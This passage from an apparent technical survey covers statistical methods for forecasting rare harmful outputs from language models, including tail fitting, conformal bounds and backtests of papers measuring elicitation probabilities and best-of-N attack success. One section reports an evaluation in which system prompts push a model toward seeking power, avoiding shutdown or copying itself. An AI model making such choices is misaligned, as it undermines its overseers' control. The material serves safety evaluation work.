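| Symmetric formula | 0.0004 to 0.11 | 13% | 0.3% |
| Parametric bootstrap, percentiles | 0.0008 to 0.13 | 11% | 1% |
| Profile likelihood | 0.0015 to 0.20 | 6% | 4% |
| Bayesian, with the prior above | 0.002 to 0.23 | 5% | 5% |

The symmetric interval covers the true value about 87% of the time, close to its nominal 90%. Nearly all of its misses are underestimates, so the true value exceeds its upper end in 13% of evaluations, rather than the 5% expected of a 95% bound. The width of the interval is proportional to the estimate of β. When an evaluation set happens to give too small an estimate, the forecast is too low and the interval is too narrow.

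The Bayesian interval has exactly the right coverage here only because of this combination of prior and tail. In general, Bayesian intervals have the stated coverage on average over truths drawn from the prior, and nobody knows whether the tails of real models resemble draws from any particular prior.

All four rows also assume that the tail is straight. The usual way to relax this is the generalised Pareto distribution, which gives the probability that a score exceeds a high threshold u by more than y, given that it exceeds u, as

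(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches 0, this becomes the exponential tail behind the Gumbel-tail method. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a finite limit. In their review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note that a large majority of well-known distributions approach this form above a high enough threshold. The theory doesn't determine whether the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores is a high enough threshold.

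Estimating the tail's shape as well as its scale makes the interval much wider. For a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 using ten scores, the standard large-sample formulas give a variance about seven times as large. The 90% interval for Q(100,000) then runs from about 3 in 10 billion to 0.47. These formulas are unreliable with only ten scores, but they indicate roughly how large the effect is. With the top 100 of 10,000 scores, the interval is 0.001 to 0.09, compared with 0.007 to 0.035 when the tail is assumed to be straight.

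### Widening the interval for bias

A forecaster could instead keep the straight line and allow for some error in it. Sasaki and Wang (2022) study this approach in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* for Pareto tails, in which the probability of exceeding x falls as a power of x. Their results also apply to the Gumbel-tail method, because a straight tail in the score ψ is a Pareto tail in 1/(−log p). The tail index, which measures how heavy a Pareto tail is, equals β.

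Sasaki and Wang first prove that an interval for the tail index can't be made arbitrarily short if it must have correct coverage for every tail that deviates from an exact Pareto tail by no more than a given amount. Its average length must be at least a fixed multiple of the largest bias that such a deviation could cause. The forecaster therefore has to assume a limit on the deviation and widen the interval to match. The limit can be estimated from data, but this requires further assumptions, and the resulting intervals lose the coverage guarantee for the whole family of tails. As a rule of thumb, Sasaki and Wang allow for a bias of up to 10% of the estimated tail index.

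The intervals, with a nominal coverage of 95%, were tested on the quantile that 1% of values exceed, using six distributions, samples of 250, 500 and 1,000, and at least 1,000 simulated data sets for each combination. Naive intervals, which ignore the possible bias, covered the true quantile in 78% to 93% of cases. The widened intervals covered it in 95% to 99%.

More data sometimes reduced the coverage of the naive intervals. For one distribution with a moderate deviation from the Pareto shape, their coverage fell from 91% with 250 observations to 86% with 500 and 78% with 1,000, while their average length halved from 8.3 to 4.2. The bias shrank more slowly than the sampling error, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Coverage of the widened intervals rose from 97% to 99%, but at 1,000 observations they were more than twice as long as the naive ones.

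The same can happen to a forecast of elicitation probabilities. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, as in the log-normal baseline of Jones and colleagues, and a forecaster fits a straight tail by likelihood and uses the symmetric formula for a 90% interval. For a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000 with ten scores, coverage is about 95%, because the interval is so wide that the bend in the true tail hardly matters. With 10,000 evaluation queries and the top 100 scores, coverage falls to just under 50%. Sasaki and Wang's 10% allowance would bring it back to about 91%. The errors in this example are overestimates, but a tail that bends the other way would produce underestimates with similarly narrow intervals.

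Sasaki and Wang also account for forecasters who may try several numbers of top scores and report the one that looks best. A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, before any allowance for bias. To remain valid for every choice between some maximum number of top scores and half that number, it has to extend 2.54 standard errors. For a tenfold range of choices, it has to extend 2.85.

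### The limit of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without any assumption about the tail. Suppose the forecaster sets aside n_c calibration queries and wants an upper bound on the score of one new query from the same source. Leaving ties aside, each of the n_c + 1 scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the new query's score exceeds the highest calibration score with probability 1/(n_c + 1). The highest calibration score is therefore an upper bound with coverage n_c/(n_c + 1), which is 99.9% for 1,000 calibration queries. For lower confidence levels, the forecaster uses a lower-ranked score.

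No method can guarantee more than this with a finite bound unless it assumes something about the tail. For any rule meant to compute a finite 99.99% upper bound from 1,000 calibration scores, there is a distribution on which it fails. This distribution has many equally likely scores, each higher than any bound the rule would compute from lower scores. The new query therefore exceeds the bound whenever it scores higher than all the calibration queries. With enough possible scores, the probability of this is as close to 1 in 1,001 as desired, about ten times the promised rate. Standard conformal methods therefore return an infinite score at such levels, which corresponds to a bound of 1 on the elicitation probability. That bound is always true but useless.

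The limit is stricter still for the worst query in a deployment. The highest of m evaluation scores is at least as high as all n deployment scores with probability m/(m + n). Reaching 95% without a tail assumption therefore requires m to be at least 19n, or 1.9 million evaluation queries for a deployment of 100,000. An upper bound on the fixed quantile Q(100,000) requires about 300,000. Either way, the forecaster would have to test more queries than the deployment contains, so the forecast would no longer extrapolate to a larger set.

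Even where the conformal guarantee applies, it holds only on average over calibration sets. If the bound is the highest of 1,000 calibration scores, a new query's score has a 0.1% chance of exceeding it on average, but for one calibration set in twenty the chance is above 0.3%.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* gets past the limit by adding an assumption about the tail. The method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest calibration scores and extrapolates from it. In the simulations, using the extrapolated quantile as the bound gave too little coverage with small samples and high confidence levels, so the method uses the upper end of a confidence interval for that quantile. If a new score stays below the quantile with probability 1 − α₁, and the interval contains the quantile with probability 1 − α₂, then the new score stays below the upper end with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1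 − α₂). For a 99.9% bound, both probabilities can be about 99.95%.

The same argument works for the worst of n queries. The worst query stays below Q(39.5n) in 97.5% of deployments, so a 97.5% upper confidence bound on Q(39.5n) is an upper bound on the worst query with at least 95% coverage. In the worked example, assuming a straight tail and using the Bayesian calculation from the table, that bound is 0.75, which would be valid but would hardly help a developer make decisions.

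*Extreme Conformal Prediction* simulates intervals for a single new value at nominal coverage levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, using 1,000 to 10,000 calibration values and repeating each setting 100 times. Only two of the ten input variables affected the values, and the noise was either heavy-tailed or normal. The method starts from a model that predicts quantiles from the inputs, and the simulations tried three: the true quantiles, a neural network, and a linear model that fitted badly.

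Average coverage of the profile-likelihood intervals reached the nominal level in every setting but one, where it fell slightly short. This held even for the badly fitting model. Bootstrap and delta-method intervals fell slightly short at the highest confidence levels. With normal noise, all of these intervals covered the true value more often than the nominal level.

With 1,000 calibration values and a nominal level of 99.999%, the software had difficulty finding the upper end of the profile-likelihood interval in 85% of repetitions. It was using 50 values to compute an interval at a confidence level of 99.9995%. The problem disappeared with 10,000 calibration values. The recommended procedure is to use the bootstrap when the likelihood calculation fails, but in that setting the bootstrap is also more likely to give too low a bound.

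### When the fitted model is wrong

Those simulations show that a bad starting model can do little harm if a separate calibration step corrects it. A 2023 forecasting competition shows what can happen without that step. The organisers of a conference on extreme values simulated 70 years of daily data for an imaginary country called Utopia and withheld the true answers. *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (André, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's entry.

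In the first task, teams had to estimate the value that a daily measurement exceeds with probability 1 in 10,000, and give a 50% interval for it, under each of 100 combinations of weather conditions. One team fitted a generalised Pareto tail whose scale depended on the season, the wind speed and one other variable. Its 50% intervals contained 14 of the 100 true values.

The team attributed the low coverage mainly to intervals that were too narrow. They suspected that their model was overfitted in some respects and too rigid in others, and it left out a variable that the true model used. Their bootstrap could not reveal these problems. They resampled blocks of days, used the fitted model to convert the results back to measurements, and refitted a model of the same form to each new data set. Every simulated data set therefore contained the original model's mistakes, and the spread between the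 refitted models reflected only sampling error.

The diagnostic plots showed that the model overestimated the most extreme values, but choosing a model from the plots alone would have produced intervals that covered even fewer of the true quantiles. The 14% is less reliable than a rate from 100 independent trials, because all the intervals came from one data set and one fitted model, so their errors are linked.

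The second task was to estimate the level that a day's value exceeds about once in 200 years, or once in 60,000 days. The team's estimate was 213.1, with a 95% interval from 209.3 to 242.1. The true value was 196.6, below the interval, even though the team had 21,000 days of data and so was extrapolating by a factor of less than three. The competition penalised underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and the team's adjustment for this had raised their estimate a little.

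### Ten years of river flow against thirty-eight

Hydrologists have records long enough to fit a method on a few years and test it on decades. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* does this with the daily flow of the Aare river in Bern. The base models, trained on data from before 1951, predicted extreme quantiles of the next day's flow from recent rainfall and upstream flow. The conformal step corrected these predictions using ten years of calibration data, and the test covered the next 38 years. Because floods in Bern depend on the season, the method gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year as the day being predicted.

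The nominal levels ran from 80% to 99.99%. The base models' predictions had too little coverage in most cases when used directly as bounds. Standard conformal prediction did well at the two lowest levels, made coverage worse at the moderately extreme ones, and gave infinite bounds at the two highest. The extreme version gave finite bounds that met the target coverage with every base model.

This study is the closest of these to a backtest, since the testers didn't choose the distribution that real flows come from. But at the 99.99% level, flows would exceed a correct bound on only 1.4 of the test days on average. If exceedances were independent, roughly a quarter of test periods of that length would still contain at most one exceedance of a bound that failed twice as often as it should. A pass at this level is therefore weak evidence, and passes with several base models on the same 38 years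 add little.

The test also left out all data after 1999 because the distribution of flows had shifted substantially. That is reasonable for a study of intervals, but a forecaster relying on these bounds in 1999 could not have excluded the flows that came later. Forecasts for a language model have the same problem when the queries it gets after release differ from those in the evaluation.

### How far simulations can take a forecaster

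Most of these studies hardly extrapolate beyond their data, even though they are about extremes. The table below converts their settings to extrapolation factors. A factor below 1 means the sample should contain at least one value beyond the target.

| Study | Sample size | Extrapolation factor | Nominal coverage | Empirical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and Wang | 250 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 95% | 78% to 93% naive, 95% to 99% widened |
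| Deuber and colleagues | 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 90% | near 90% with a bootstrapped tail fit, sometimes far lower with small resamples |
| André and colleagues, first task | 21,000 | 0.5 | 50% | 14% |
| André and colleagues, second task | 21,000 | 2.9 | 95% | one interval, which missed |
| *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, simulations | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.1 to 100 | 99.9% to 99.999% | at or above nominal in all but one setting, with profile likelihood |

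Only the last study extrapolates by a factor of 100, as the worked example does. Its good results came from fitting 50 to 500 values, whereas the Gumbel-tail method fits ten, and from intervals that in many settings covered the true value more often than required. The naive intervals of Sasaki and Wang failed even without extrapolation, and the same error in the tail index would shift the forecast more at a factor of 100.

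Simulations can't show whether real elicitation probabilities have the tail that the method assumes. The simulated data came from smooth, well-known distributions, such as the normal, Student's t and Pareto, and mild variations on them. Real queries are a mixture that may include the rare, much riskier kind discussed earlier. Engelke and colleagues point out that there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee there has to come from an assumption.

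If the evaluation set contains none of the riskier kind, every interval in this section applies only to the ordinary queries. In the earlier example, where one query in 10,000 is of the riskier kind, coverage for the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 can fall to about 10% if the risky queries lie well above what the ordinary tail predicts, however carefully the forecaster computed the interval. A forecaster could simulate such a mixture, but would have to guess how common and how risky the rare kind is. Simulation is still useful for rejecting methods, since one that fails on a perfectly straight tail has little chance on real queries. To learn whether the remaining methods work, the forecaster has to measure real queries that were not used for fitting.

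## Testing forecasts on larger sets of held-out queries

A backtest on a real model needs measured elicitation probabilities for many more queries than the forecaster uses for fitting. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance they studied. Even a pool of that size yields very few separate trials when the held-out sets are large, and some ways of getting more trials from it make a method look better tested than it is.

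### How many trials a pool contains

In the simplest sound design, the tester cuts the shuffled pool into separate sets of m + n queries, so that every query takes part in only one trial. Jones and colleagues followed this design for worst-query risk. With a pool of 100,000 and m = 1,000, it gives these numbers of trials:

| Held-out size n | Separate trials | Chance that a random held-out set contains the pool's worst query |
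|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 20% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 30% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 40% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 1 | 90% |

At n = 50,000, a second trial would need 102,000 queries. At this n and above, each combination of model and behaviour gives only one trial, so its empirical coverage can only be 0% or 100%. Further trials have to come from other models and behaviours.

The tester could instead split the same pool at random a thousand times. Each split gives a new evaluation set and therefore a new fit, but rarely a new outcome. A held-out set of 90,000 contains the pool's worst query in 90% of splits, and the second-worst query sets the outcome in another 9%. About 990 of the 1,000 intervals are therefore tested against one of the same two numbers.

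Coverage across re-splits then depends heavily on how typical the score of the pool's worst query is for a maximum. For example, with m = 1,000, n = 90,000 and ten fitted scores, a correct 90% prediction interval from the variance formula contains that score in about 94% of re-splits if the score is average for a maximum, but in only about 65% if it is a one-in-50 extreme. The tester would therefore praise a correct method in the first case and reject the same method in the second.

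Re-using the pool works better for a confidence interval around a quantile that lies well inside the pool's range. In a pool of 100,000, about ten queries reach Q(10,000), so the tenth-highest value is a fair estimate of it. The tester can split the pool into 100 separate evaluation sets of 1,000, fit each one, and compare each fit's interval for Q(10,000) with an estimate from the other 99,000 queries. The error in that estimate adds about 5% to the variance of the comparison, which would lower the coverage of a correct 90% interval to about 89%. This gives 100 nearly independent fits instead of nine, though all are compared with almost the same target. The method doesn't work for Q(100,000), because only about one query in the pool reaches it.

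### Trials that share queries

Trials from different models are not independent if the models answered the same queries. Jones and colleagues tested four models on 19 substances, which makes 76 combinations but only 19 pools of queries. An unusually effective query may raise the outcome for several models at once. The models were also related, because Anthropic had made two of them from the other two, which were base models. If the errors of models on the same pool had a correlation of 0.5, the 76 combinations would carry about as much information as 30 independent ones.

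The held-out sets for different deployment sizes also overlap. If a set of 80,000 queries lies inside one of 90,000, the two have the same worst query with probability 8/9. One lucky or unlucky query can therefore produce most of the results in a table with nine deployment sizes, so the table doesn't provide nine independent confirmations. To see how much the result depends on a few pools, the tester can compute coverage for each substance separately, or leave out one substance at a time and see how much total coverage changes.

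Leakage is a different problem, in which information about the held-out outcome gets into the fit. It often happens because near-copies of a query fall on both sides of the split. Whether these do harm depends on what the forecast is for. Jones and colleagues drew their queries independently from one model with one prompt, so the queries surely include many similar ones, but so would a deployment made up of further draws from that prompt. A developer who wants a forecast for requests from new users has to keep all queries from one user, or all versions of one request, on the same side of the split. Otherwise the evaluation set will contain examples of every risky topic in the held-out set, which a real evaluation set may not.

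### Tuning and selection

The forecaster can also leak information by choosing settings after seeing the held-out results. The Gumbel-tail method has several settings, including the number of top scores to fit, the transformation and the estimate of survival probability. Suppose a forecaster tries ten variants whose intervals all have a true coverage of 80%, tests each in 20 trials and reports the best. If the variants' results were independent, the best would show about 93% coverage on average. Variants fitted to the same data resemble one another, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but the best result would still tend to overstate coverage. Jones and colleagues give no reason for fitting ten scores rather than five or twenty. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the settings on some substances and measuring coverage on others.

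Many tests keep only the evaluation sets in which nothing went wrong, because a developer who has already seen the failure has less need of a forecast. These sets tend to contain fewer high-risk queries than average, which lowers the forecasts. In the worked example, one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001. A little over a third of evaluation sets with 1,000 queries contain no such query, and if the forecaster keeps only those, the estimated scale β of the tail is about 26% too small on average. The typical forecast for n = 100,000 drops from 0.017 to about 0.004. The Bayesian upper bound, which fails in 5% of all evaluations on a straight tail, fails in about 14% of the selected ones.

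Selection has little effect when the threshold is far beyond the evaluation set. If only one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, for example, 99% of evaluation sets qualify. A tester should therefore report coverage for the selected sets separately and state what share of all sets they make up. Selecting trials by what happened in the held-out set is worse, because it removes the outcomes that could show a forecast to be too high.

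### Errors in the measured outcome

When elicitation probabilities come from sampled outputs, the tester never sees the true outcome. Angell and colleagues took 10,000 outputs per query as their reference. If ten of those outputs are harmful, the estimate is 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (Their footnote prints the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the estimate and must be a slip in the exponent.)

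An almost fourfold range matters little when the forecast interval is several hundredfold wide, as the prediction interval for 100,000 queries was in the worked example. It matters more for the best case in that example, an interval from 0.007 to 0.035 based on 10,000 evaluation queries, where noise in the outcome could turn many hits into misses. The highest of many noisy estimates is also biased upward, as described earlier. The tester can remove most of this bias by remeasuring the queries with the highest first estimates, using fresh outputs.

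Fresh outputs cost money, but few queries need them. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to rank among the highest, since the method doesn't use them. Stopping early would also work for the held-out queries.

### Forecasts for 19 substances and four models

Jones and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Ten of the 19 substances were chemical and nine were biological. They generated the queries with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing. The paper's main experiments measured the probability that a model would answer with one specified harmful sentence. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all from 2024. The evaluation sizes were 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, and the deployment sizes ran from 10,000 to 90,000 in steps of 10,000, so the extrapolation factor ranged from 10 to 900.

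The paper mostly reports the mean absolute log error, which is the average distance between forecast and outcome in powers of ten. An error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Experiment | Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Error of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specified sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 2.37 (log-normal) |
| One specified sentence, m = 1,000 | Worst-query risk | 1.34 | 2.33 (log-normal) |
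| One specified sentence, m = 1,000 | Aggregate risk | 1.29 | 2.52 (log-normal) |
| One key word of the sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.66 (log-normal) |
| Repeated sampling | Worst-query risk | 0.17 | 0.47 (highest evaluation value) |
| Multiple-choice questions | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 (log-normal) |
| Multiple-choice questions | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 (log-normal) |

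For worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail method improved much more with extra evaluation data than the log-normal baseline. Its error fell by 0.68 when the number of evaluation queries, m, rose from 100 to 1,000, while the baseline's error fell by 0.08. At m = 100 and n = 10,000, the baseline had a slightly lower error, 2.10 compared with 2.15.

At m = 100, the Gumbel-tail error drops from 1.87 at n = 80,000 to 1.33 at n = 90,000, although the longer forecast should be harder. The drop probably comes from the query pools. Before testing, the experimenters removed every query that contained the key word of the answer, so some pools held fewer than 100,000 queries and may have been too small for a trial at n = 90,000. Leaving out the substances with those pools would explain the drop.

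The test of aggregate risk went up to n = 500,000, but the experimenters drew queries with replacement from pools of 100,000, so at that size each query appears about five times on average. No query riskier than the worst in the original pool can appear, and the paper notes that this slightly understates the true risk. The evaluation queries also reappear in the deployment unless the tester removes them first. The test checks whether many small probabilities add up as forecast, but it can't check the part of the tail beyond one in 100,000.

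The experiment on behaviour frequency separates sampling error from error that the evaluation sets share. For each substance, the experimenters drew 1,000 random evaluation sets and made a forecast whenever no query in the set exceeded the threshold. Individual forecasts had an average error of 0.80. Averaging the forecasts over all the evaluation sets for the same setting reduced the error to 0.38. Averaging cancels sampling error, so the remaining 0.38 is shared error, such as error from a wrong tail shape. An interval based only on sampling error would omit this shared error. For the log-normal baseline, averaging lowered the error only from 3.66 to 3.45, so such intervals would be narrow and far from the true values.

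### Repeated sampling and multiple-choice questions

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that comes closer to real misuse because it isn't limited to one wording. They sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an output as harmful if it contained the key word. The test used 10,000 queries in total, with n from 1,000 to 10,000, and included only substances for which every query in a first small sample had an elicitation probability below 0.5. At n = 10,000, no queries are left for a separate evaluation set, and the paper does not explain how they handled that setting.

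The average absolute log error was 0.172 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. An error of 0.17 means that forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. These errors are far smaller than the 1.67 for specified sentences, and much of the difference comes from the scale of the probabilities. The worst queries here often had elicitation probabilities above 0.5, and a forecast of 0.5 can't be too low by more than a factor of two.

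The paper also reports that the forecasts correctly predicted a worst query above 0.5 in 75% of cases. According to the appendix, these cases include only trials in which the evaluation set stayed below 0.5 and the held-out set went above it. The 75% is therefore the share of those trials in which the method predicted the crossing, and a method that always forecast 0.9 would score 100%. Without the number of false alarms, the 75% can't be read as coverage.

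The third set of trials tested forecasts of misaligned actions. The experimenters generated about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up an assistant for some role) and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, under each one, to pick the misaligned answer to a two-choice question. The questions offered the model chances to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline.

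When the experimenters kept only evaluation sets in which no prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, the Gumbel-tail method's absolute error rose to 0.14 and its log error rose from 0.06 to 0.19. Some of this rise is expected, because the filter removed questions on which a prompt had already pushed the probability close to 1, and those leave little to forecast. But the remaining sets are the ones for which a developer would want a forecast. On averages and other summaries over ten questions at a time, the method no longer beat the baseline, with an absolute error of 0.07 against the baseline's 0.06.

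### What these errors imply about coverage

Jones and colleagues found that 72% of their worst-query forecasts for specified sentences were within a factor of ten of the outcome. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. These shares measure a kind of coverage, with a band that extends a factor of ten either side of the forecast. But the band was equally wide for 100 evaluation queries and for 1,000, and nobody had claimed in advance that it would contain 72% or 86% of outcomes. A stated interval can pass a coverage test only if its width changes with the number of evaluation queries and its expected coverage is given in advance.

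The fixed band is also much stricter for some forecasts than for others. The method assumes a straight tail on the score scale, where raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.1 is a step of 0.69, but raising it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹, also a factor of ten, is a step of only 0.05. Specified sentences can have extremely low probabilities, so a small error in the fitted line can put a forecast outside the band, whereas no outcome could be above the band for a forecast of 0.2.

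If the 72% and the average error of 1.67 describe the same forecasts, the 28% outside the band were wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 2,500. That minimum assumes every forecast inside the band was wrong by the full factor of ten. Doubling the width of the band would therefore not bring coverage anywhere near 100%. An interval for these forecasts would have to be very wide in some cases, and a good method would recognise which ones.

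The forecast was below the outcome in 34% of the misuse trials and 24% of the multiple-choice trials, so a developer who treated the central forecast as an upper bound would have found that it held 66% and 76% of the time. Both rates of underestimation are below the 63% benchmark, which means both sets of forecasts tend to be too high.

A bent tail may not be the main cause. By a rough calculation from the errors that Schwarzer and Niekum report, the noise and upward bias of a regression on ten scores would together lower the rate of underestimates to about 40% even on a perfectly straight tail. The 34% is fairly close to that, but the 24% is further away and falls with longer extrapolation. With 100 evaluation prompts, underestimates fell from 27% of trials at n = 10,000 to 17% at n = 90,000. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues also noticed that the overestimates grew with the length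 of the forecast, which either the regression's bias or a downward bend would cause.

The multiple-choice figures come from fewer trials than they seem to. For n of 50,000 or more, every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of trials out of 109. This is consistent with one trial per question, although the appendix lists 107 questions. All the trials use one model and one pool of system prompts. A prompt that makes the model seek power in one scenario is likely to do so in others, so the trials are far from independent.

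The other experiment tested whether forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget choose between a cheap and an expensive model to write the test queries. The tester would pick the model forecast to find the riskier query. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. They were right in 79% of the settings where the true difference was more than a factor of 100, so a tester who relied on them would still have chosen wrongly in about one in five of the cases where the choice mattered most.

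This analysis didn't require intervals, but the same data could test them. At m = 1,000, full pools would give 23 separate trials for each substance and model across the nine deployment sizes, or about 1,750 in all, though these would come from only 19 pools. A researcher with the stored elicitation probabilities could compute each of the previous section's intervals on every evaluation set and count the hits without querying the models again.

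### Paraphrases on both sides of a split

Angell and colleagues tested forecasts on a different kind of pool, 7,725 queries that another model, Grok-3, produced by rewriting 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. They estimated each query's elicitation probability by importance sampling. They put a random 30% of the queries in the evaluation set and 70% in the held-out set, so the extrapolation factor was only 2.3. They then used the evaluation set to estimate the probability that the worst held-out query would exceed each threshold.

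They describe the split as random and mention no grouping by original request. With 25 versions of each request, there is about a 96% chance that a random split puts at least one version of every request on each side. On average, the evaluation set contains seven or eight versions of each request. The test therefore shows how well the method forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but provides little evidence about requests on new topics.

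The overlap matters less because versions of the same request can differ greatly in risk. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was five in a trillion in the original wording and 0.0015 in the riskiest rewrite. An evaluation set with seven versions of a request can easily miss the worst one. Still, some requests have much riskier rewrites than others, and a random split lets the forecaster see some versions of each request. To remove this advantage, a tester could put about 93 of the original requests, with all their rewrites, in the evaluation set and hold out the other 216.

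Angell and colleagues also fitted no tail for the forecast. They used the observed distribution of the evaluation set directly, which can work for a factor of 2.3 but cannot forecast values above the highest one observed. Just below that value, the method gives a 90% chance that the worst held-out query will be higher, but at that value and above it gives zero. If the queries were independent draws, the worst held-out query would exceed the highest evaluation value with probability 70%.

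The paper presents the result as a graph and calls the approximation reliable, but it reports no intervals or coverage. Both sides of the split also depend on the same importance-sampling procedure, so comparing them would not reveal an error common to all the estimates. The experimenters did check some of the riskiest rewrites by ordinary sampling, with 200 outputs each, and the results agreed with the estimates.

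### Forecasts over repeated attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate to more attempts per request rather than to more requests. They forecast what share of the same 159 harmful requests will get at least one harmful answer as the number of attempts per request grows from 100 to 1,000.

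Their model assumes that the probability of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (unrelated to the tail scale β). The number of successes in a fixed number of attempts then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which they fit to the observed counts by maximum likelihood. For large N, the share of requests with no success after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Their preferred forecast starts from the share observed after the small number of attempts:

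share after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share after 100 attempts) × (100/N)^α.

If 80% of requests have had a success after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 92%.

The parameter α describes the lower end of the distribution, where the most resistant requests are, while the forecast of a worst query depends on the upper end. A good result for one therefore gives no reason to expect a good result for the other, even on the same model.

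Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack method, model and automated judge. Their beta-binomial forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, though the paper's introduction gives 1.25. A simple baseline that treats each request's observed success rate as exact was off by 12.04 points, because it predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never have one. With only 40 of the 159 requests, the average error of the beta-binomial forecasts rose to 2.9 points.

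They also give a formula for a confidence interval, but don't report how often the interval contained the outcome. The formula computes a range for α and converts the ends of that range into shares. In the example above, a standard error of 0.05 in α would give a 95% interval from about 90% to 94%. The formula treats the observed 80% as exact. This matters little if the forecast is for the same 159 requests, but for a fresh sample of 159, the 80% alone has a margin of error of about six points either way.

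The published results allow a crude check. Feng and colleagues repeated each forecast five times with different draws of 100 attempts and reported the mean and standard deviation. A band of two standard deviations around the mean contains the measured share in only 6 of the 12 combinations. If sampling variation were the only source of error, it should contain nearly all of them. The mean forecast was below the measured share in 9 of the 12, and Feng and colleagues identify underestimation as the main remaining error.

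At least part of the shortfall comes from assuming a beta distribution. The distribution failed or nearly failed a goodness-of-fit test in three combinations, all of which are among the six misses. But it passed in the other three misses, so a developer couldn't rely on the test to identify bad forecasts. Leakage is a minor worry because the 100 attempts used for each fit made up only 1% of the 10,000 used to measure the outcome.

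Pernice and Aranguri score their estimates only by how well the estimates rank requests that got at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts above requests that got none, which does not test coverage.

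## Reading coverage counts and calibration plots

A backtest produces a list of hits and misses. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent trials, each on its own pool of queries. In each trial, the forecaster gives prediction intervals for the worst held-out query at four nominal levels. The table shows invented results.

| Nominal coverage | Hits in 20 trials | Empirical coverage | 95% error bar | Outcomes above the interval | Outcomes below the interval |
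|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 40% | 19% to 64% | 9 | 3 |
| 80% | 13 | 65% | 41% to 85% | 6 | 1 |
| 90% | 16 | 80% | 56% to 94% | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 17 | 85% | 62% to 97% | 3 | 0 |

A calibration plot puts nominal coverage on the horizontal axis and empirical coverage on the vertical axis. Correct intervals give points near the diagonal, and the error bars show how far chance could move them. The lower end of a bar is the true coverage at which a method would have a 2.5% probability of getting at least the observed number of hits. The upper end is the true coverage at which it would have a 2.5% probability of getting at most that number.

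All four points lie below the diagonal, but every bar crosses it. Sixteen hits in 20 are compatible with a true coverage of 90%, and also with one of 60%. Narrowing the bar at 90% to about five points either side would take about 140 trials. The four low points are also not independent evidence of low coverage, because the intervals are nested. An outcome outside the 95% interval is outside the other three as well, so the same three trials lower every point.

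### Too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place

Suppose that forecast errors on the score scale follow a normal distribution. A very large backtest would then find these coverages for three kinds of faulty interval:

| Nominal coverage | About a third too narrow | Twice too wide | Too low by one standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 82% | 33% |
| 80% | 62% | 99% | 60% |
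| 90% | 74% | 99.9% | 74% |
| 95% | 82% | over 99.9% | 83% |

Intervals that are too wide put the points above the diagonal. The narrow intervals and the low ones give almost the same curve below it, so readers can't distinguish them on a plot of total coverage. With the narrow 90% interval, 13% of outcomes lie above it and 13% below, compared with 26% above and 0.4% below for the low one. A developer who uses the upper end of either interval as a 95% upper bound expects it to fail in 5% of trials, but it fails in 13% for the narrow interval and 26% for the low one. If the interval were too high by the same amount, total coverage would again be 74%, but the upper bound would fail in only 0.4% of trials.

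Plotting the misses above and below the intervals separately makes the difference visible. In the invented backtest, the 90% intervals had four misses. A correct method would average two and would have four or more 13% of the time, so the total looks unremarkable. But all four outcomes were above their intervals. A correct method would average one miss there and would have four or more only 1.6% of the time, so the upper bound looks clearly too low.

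One way to plot this is to treat the upper end of each interval as a separate bound. The bounds that should hold in 75%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% of trials held in 55%, 70%, 80% and 85%, respectively. The tester has to choose this comparison before seeing the results, because checking both sides and reporting the worse one roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm.

### The proportion-of-failures test

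Banks have long had to judge forecasts from counts of misses. They report a value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a stated share of days, often 1%. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that compares the observed share of misses with the stated one. For x misses in N trials and a stated miss rate p, the statistic is

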